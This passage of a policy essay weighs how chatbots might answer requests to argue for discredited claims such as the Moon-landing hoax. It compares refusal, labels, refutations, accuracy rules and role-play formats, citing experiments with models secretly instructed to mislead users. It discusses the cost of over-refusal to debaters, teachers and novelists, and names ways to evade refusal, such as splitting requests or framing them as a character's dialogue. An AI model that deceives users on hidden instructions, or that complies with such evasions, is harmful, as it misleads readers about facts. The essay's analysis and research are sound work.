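These figures don't show what the models would do for a student who openly asks for a steelman, because the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to mislead people who had not asked for a one-sided case. A model could refuse to do that and still help the student. The APE judge also checks only whether a reply attempts to persuade, so its score can't show whether the reply included a good refutation. To test the student's case, researchers would have to request the argument openly, fact-check it, and grade how well any refutation answered each point. They should then ask for a copy without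 the refutation, since some users will.

### Refusing

The best evidence for declining to write the argument comes from the results for GPT-5.2. People's belief in their theory fell, and the share who said they would publicly post in support of it fell by 20.8 percentage points.

But most of those people heard the case against their theory, which a bare refusal doesn't provide. The second experiment by Costello and colleagues gives rough figures for comparing the alternatives: belief changed by +11.9 points after the argument alone, −12.9 after the case against the theory and −3.2 after the argument and a correction. Suppose a model declines to write the argument and explains why the claim is false, but a share *e* of users ignore the explanation and find a bare argument elsewhere. Then

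average change in belief = 11.9*e* − 12.9(1 − *e*)

Declining with an explanation leaves people less convinced of the claim than a corrected argument does (a change in belief of −3.2), as long as *e*, the share of users who go elsewhere, is below about 39 per cent. If an attached refutation only returned belief to its starting level, the threshold would be 52 per cent.

On these figures, a well-refuted steelman is better for the person who asks than a bare refusal, even if nobody evades the refusal. Users who accept a bare refusal learn nothing, and those who go elsewhere become more convinced of the false claim. If a share *e* of users go elsewhere, the average change in belief is 11.9*e*, which can't be below zero. The calculation leaves out people who see the text later, and it assumes that users read an attached refutation to the end.

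Refusal hurts debaters, teachers and novelists the most, because they get no text at all. It also obstructs research like that of Spearing and colleagues, who needed a misleading article to test corrections. Refusal is also easy to evade, since three of the four models in the table usually complied, and a user can ask for the reasons one at a time or present the request as dialogue for a character.

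### Writing the argument bare or with a label

A bare argument has no downside for legitimate users, and it is a sensible default for opinions, such as views on limits to building height. For discredited claims, the evidence is against it. In the British chatbot experiment, people who had read the chatbot's persuasive instructions still changed their views about half as much as the others. This weakens the best defence of bare arguments, which is that people who request a one-sided text know it is one-sided. People who receive the text secondhand may not know this.

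A label is the easiest thing to add, and its effect depends on its wording. The experiments described earlier give little reason to label a text only as AI-written, and more reason to state that its claim is false. A label such as "Astronauts landed on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972" also gives the reader something to check, unlike "this text is a persuasive exercise." Anyone can remove either one-line label by copying only the text below it.

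### Attaching a point-by-point refutation

A refutation answers the reasons that a label leaves unanswered, and detailed refutations seem to work better than brief ones. Refuting the claim is also compatible with OpenAI's new text. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI tells its models to consider how users might respond to relevant information and overlooked consequences, but not to treat a predicted decision as one the user has made. In the Moon request, that favours explaining camera exposure to the user and letting her decide what to do with the explanation.

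Whether an added refutation is useful or inconvenient depends on the user. A debater benefits from it, since it lists what her opponent is likely to say. A novelist has to cut it from a character's speech. A teacher who wants students to find the error themselves doesn't want the answer printed underneath, though the model could put it on a separate answer sheet.

Users with legitimate purposes can ask the model to leave out the refutation, and so can a propagandist. How the model responds depends on the authority of the rule that calls for a refutation. In the 2025 Model Spec, nobody could override the most basic rules, users or developers could override others with an explicit instruction, and the context of a request was enough to override guidelines.

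If models attach a refutation unless the user explicitly tells them not to, users who never thought about it keep it, and those with a reason to remove it can. This avoids much of the trouble with both a looser and a stricter rule. If attaching a refutation were only a guideline, a request for a "speech" might be enough for a model to drop it. If nobody could override the rule, novelists and teachers would have to delete the refutation by hand every time. The stricter rule wouldn't stop a determined propagandist either, since deleting the refutation takes only a few seconds.

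The model can also rebut each point directly after making it, so that no long block of the reply contains only the argument. This can reduce the chance that someone copying the reply accidentally leaves out the rebuttals. However, a debater couldn't read the reply out as a speech, and no known experiment has tested whether people copy the rebuttals along with the points.

### Using only accurate statements

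When Costello and colleagues restricted GPT-4o to accurate statements, it still raised belief in conspiracy theories, though by less. Requiring accuracy therefore helps but is not enough. Stray (2025) makes the same point about AI in politics in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, noting that there are many ways to deceive people using only true facts.

Costello and colleagues distinguish between the *local* truth of each statement and the *global* truth of the conclusion. A developer can't require both without banning steelmen of discredited claims, since a steelman of a discredited claim has a false conclusion by definition.

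A less drastic rule would require every statement to be true and forbid leaving out a fact that would overturn the inference. The model could then mention the black sky only if it also mentioned the camera's exposure. OpenAI's 2025 rule against lying by omission is close to this, but users could waive it. A rule they couldn't waive would weaken many arguments for false claims so much that some users would no longer consider them the strongest case.

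An accuracy rule would hardly hinder honest debaters, since an opponent could expose an invented fact. Novelists and satirists need invented material, so the rule would have to allow it when they ask. A propagandist can then claim to be writing satire, or take an accurate argument and add the lies himself. Automatic monitors may also miss paltering (misleading people with true statements), as human fact-checkers do.

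### Describing what believers argue

A model can write that believers in the hoax take the black sky as proof of a studio, instead of writing that the black sky proves the astronauts were in a studio. OpenAI used this form in its 2025 example of the undecided father, where the acceptable reply reported what supporters of the other candidate argue.

The evidence for attributing an argument to its believers is indirect, since no known experiment has compared an argument with a description of the same argument. In the research on repeated claims, qualifying words such as "it is unlikely that" reduced belief in the statements they introduced. "Believers argue that" is weaker, because it names a source without denying the claim. Unlike an opening notice, it can appear in every sentence, so it remains when someone copies a paragraph. The sleeper effect experiments suggest that readers may still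 forget it.

Someone who wants to understand a relative's belief in the hoax loses little by reading a description of the belief instead of a persuasive speech. The description can also include things the speech would leave out, such as why believers distrust NASA. A debater has to rewrite the description before she can use it. A user can evade the rule with one more message, asking the model to put the description in a believer's own words.

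### Offering a correction afterwards

A model can also offer to argue the other side once the user has the text. Corrective conversations reduced belief in all four experiments by Costello and colleagues, and in the fourth they also preserved the benefit for people who had heard the case against their theory. A developer could therefore have the model make this offer after any such conversation with little risk of undoing a good effect.

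This option works only if the user accepts the offer. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, whereas a chatbot user can close the window. Nobody seems to have measured how many would stay. A debater has a reason to stay, since she can practise her replies, but someone the argument has just convinced may see no need to. The offer also can't help people who see the text later, so it works better alongside a refutation than in place of one.

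### The case for permissiveness

People can't answer an argument they have never heard in a convincing form. A doctor who knows only a weak version of the case against a vaccine will be unprepared for a parent who has read a stronger one. McGuire's single-session experiment suggests the same, because a refutation used by itself worked only if it answered the attack's own arguments. Someone therefore has to state the argument accurately before anyone can write a good refutation.

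A restrictive rule also requires someone to decide which claims are too discredited to defend. Explaining its approach to the Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The same concern applies to judging facts. If a few companies write most of the world's chatbot rules, their mistakes about what is false will affect many people at once. For example, a chatbot that refused to argue against the yearly chest X-rays in McGuire's experiments would have shielded a mistaken recommendation from criticism.

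OpenAI has described intellectual freedom as the idea that AI should help people "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions". In its 2025 rules it went further, calling refusal to discuss a polarising subject an agenda in itself, because silence favours the accepted view. Someone who already suspects NASA of a cover-up may take a refusal as confirmation, though the results for GPT-5.2 show no such reaction on average. Those participants hadn't asked for the argument, however, so they had less reason to feel that the model was withholding something.

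Refusal may also prevent very little. Books, films and websites already claim that the Moon landings were faked, for example, and a chatbot's version adds little to them. OpenAI reasoned similarly in its 2025 Model Spec, which let models translate or summarise sensitive material that a user had supplied, because the user already had it.

### The case for restriction

The case for letting models write these arguments is stronger for the person who asks than for anyone else who reads the text. A student who asks for the case for the hoax has chosen to read it and has seen the refutation, while her classmates' parents, who find the argument on a forum, have done neither. The developer can't add a refutation once the text has left the conversation, and the calculation in the section on detached arguments shows that a fairly small share of readers who see the argument alone can cancel the benefit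 to the rest.

A developer also can't easily tell which readers need protection. Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments and estimated how much people's belief in a theory would differ depending on whether they got the case for it or the case against it. Among these undecided participants, the gap was 39.1 points for the most movable quarter and still a considerable 17.5 points for the least movable. People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while those who used it often moved less. Politics, age, race and religion made no reliable difference, so a filter based on demographics would be a poor way to choose whom to protect.

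A chatbot also differs from a debating partner in scale. A person might spend an afternoon writing one steelman for a friend. A model can write hundreds of versions in that time at almost no cost, and the user can post them under hundreds of names. Free inquiry is a good reason to let people hear an argument they want to hear, but a much weaker reason to supply unlimited advocacy for strangers who didn't request it.

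A restrictive rule also does not have to keep anyone ignorant. A model that declines to write the speech can still explain that hoax believers point to the black sky and the crooked shadows, and why those points persuade people. The doctor can learn every objection to the vaccine from a similar explanation. She loses the polished advocacy, but she needs that only if she wants to practise arguing against it. This answers much of the argument from understanding, but not the objection that companies will sometimes be wrong about what is false.

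### Private chats, bulk production and hidden instructions

When someone in a private chat openly asks for an argument for a false claim, the evidence favours giving an accurate argument and including a detailed refutation unless the user opts out. The user knows what she asked for, and the refutation reaches the same reader as the argument, at least at first. Declining with a full explanation might lower belief in the claim further among undecided users, but would give debaters and teachers less of what they need.

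When a customer's software requests thousands of texts and publishes them automatically, a refutation doesn't help the public because the software can remove it first. The model may also process each request separately, which makes the problem hard to detect. In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that rules for model behaviour can't easily prevent spam and scams, which depend on how people use a text afterwards, and said it dealt with them mainly through system-level measures. Its usage policies also prohibited producing political messages at scale. Limiting accounts that request large numbers of similar arguments for discredited claims would likewise do more than adding a caveat to each argument.

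Hidden instructions are a separate problem, and the experiments by Costello and colleagues resemble it most closely. A company could build a chatbot that appears neutral but tells customers that a vaccine is dangerous. The 2025 rules gave developers wide freedom to set a chatbot's point of view, even though users might not know about it, but warned that some deception broke the usage policies. The case for a firm prohibition is strongest here because debaters, teachers and novelists don't need a model to mislead an unsuspecting person about a fact. Researchers sometimes do, but they can work under ethical supervision and correct their participants afterwards.

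### Classrooms and health advice

In a classroom, a teacher can supply the refutation that a text leaves out and check that students have understood it. A text that only argues for a false claim is therefore less risky there than in a private chat, as long as the lesson gets to the refutation and students are present for it.

Models have less room for error with false health claims, since a person who believes one may refuse treatment before seeing a correction. In 2025, OpenAI committed to easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information and asked models to take more care where mistakes could do serious harm. Instead of writing a complete article against a vaccine for a nurse in training, a model could play a worried parent, raise one objection at a time, and explain the evidence after each of the nurse's replies. The nurse would get realistic practice, and nobody could copy a finished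 piece of propaganda from the conversation.

This approach also works without the model having to believe the nurse. Anyone can claim to be a nurse, and a rule that provides a persuasive article to people who give a good reason mostly benefits those who invent one. A safer format can serve both the nurse and an undecided parent who asks the same thing.

### Settled facts, live disputes and new rumours

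A model shouldn't refute a claim that informed people still disagree about, because a refutation presents one side's answer as the truth. For controversial topics, Stray proposes a standard he calls *maximum equal approval*. The same percentage of people on each side should agree that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage should be as high as possible. For a question such as whether to raise taxes on the rich, a model could meet this standard by giving each side's best case in terms its supporters would accept.

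The standard of equal approval doesn't suit settled facts, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a reply states that the Moon landings happened and accurately describes the hoax believers' reasons. Of the people who accept the landings, 95 per cent call it fair, but only 30 per cent of hoax believers do. A second reply treats the landings as an open question, and 50 per cent of each group call it fair. Only the second reply meets the standard, although the first is more accurate. Stray offers the standard only for controversial topics, so a developer has to decide first whether a topic is controversial.

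That decision is easy for the Moon landings and tax policy, but harder for rent control, where most experts agree but the evidence is less conclusive. In such cases, the model can report how strong the agreement is and what the dissenters argue, without calling their view discredited. A mistaken "false" label would make people resist a sound argument, just as the warnings about political bias made them resist the economists' consensus.

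New rumours need more caution than famous hoaxes. If someone asks for the best case that a vaccine batch has killed children in his town, few readers will know anything that contradicts it, and the model may have no published refutation to draw on. A chatbot's argument could be the first well-written one, so the defence that such material already exists doesn't apply. The rumour may also turn out to be partly true. The model would do better to explain what people are claiming, what investigators have established and what nobody knows yet, and not write the persuasive case until it has enough evidence to answer it.
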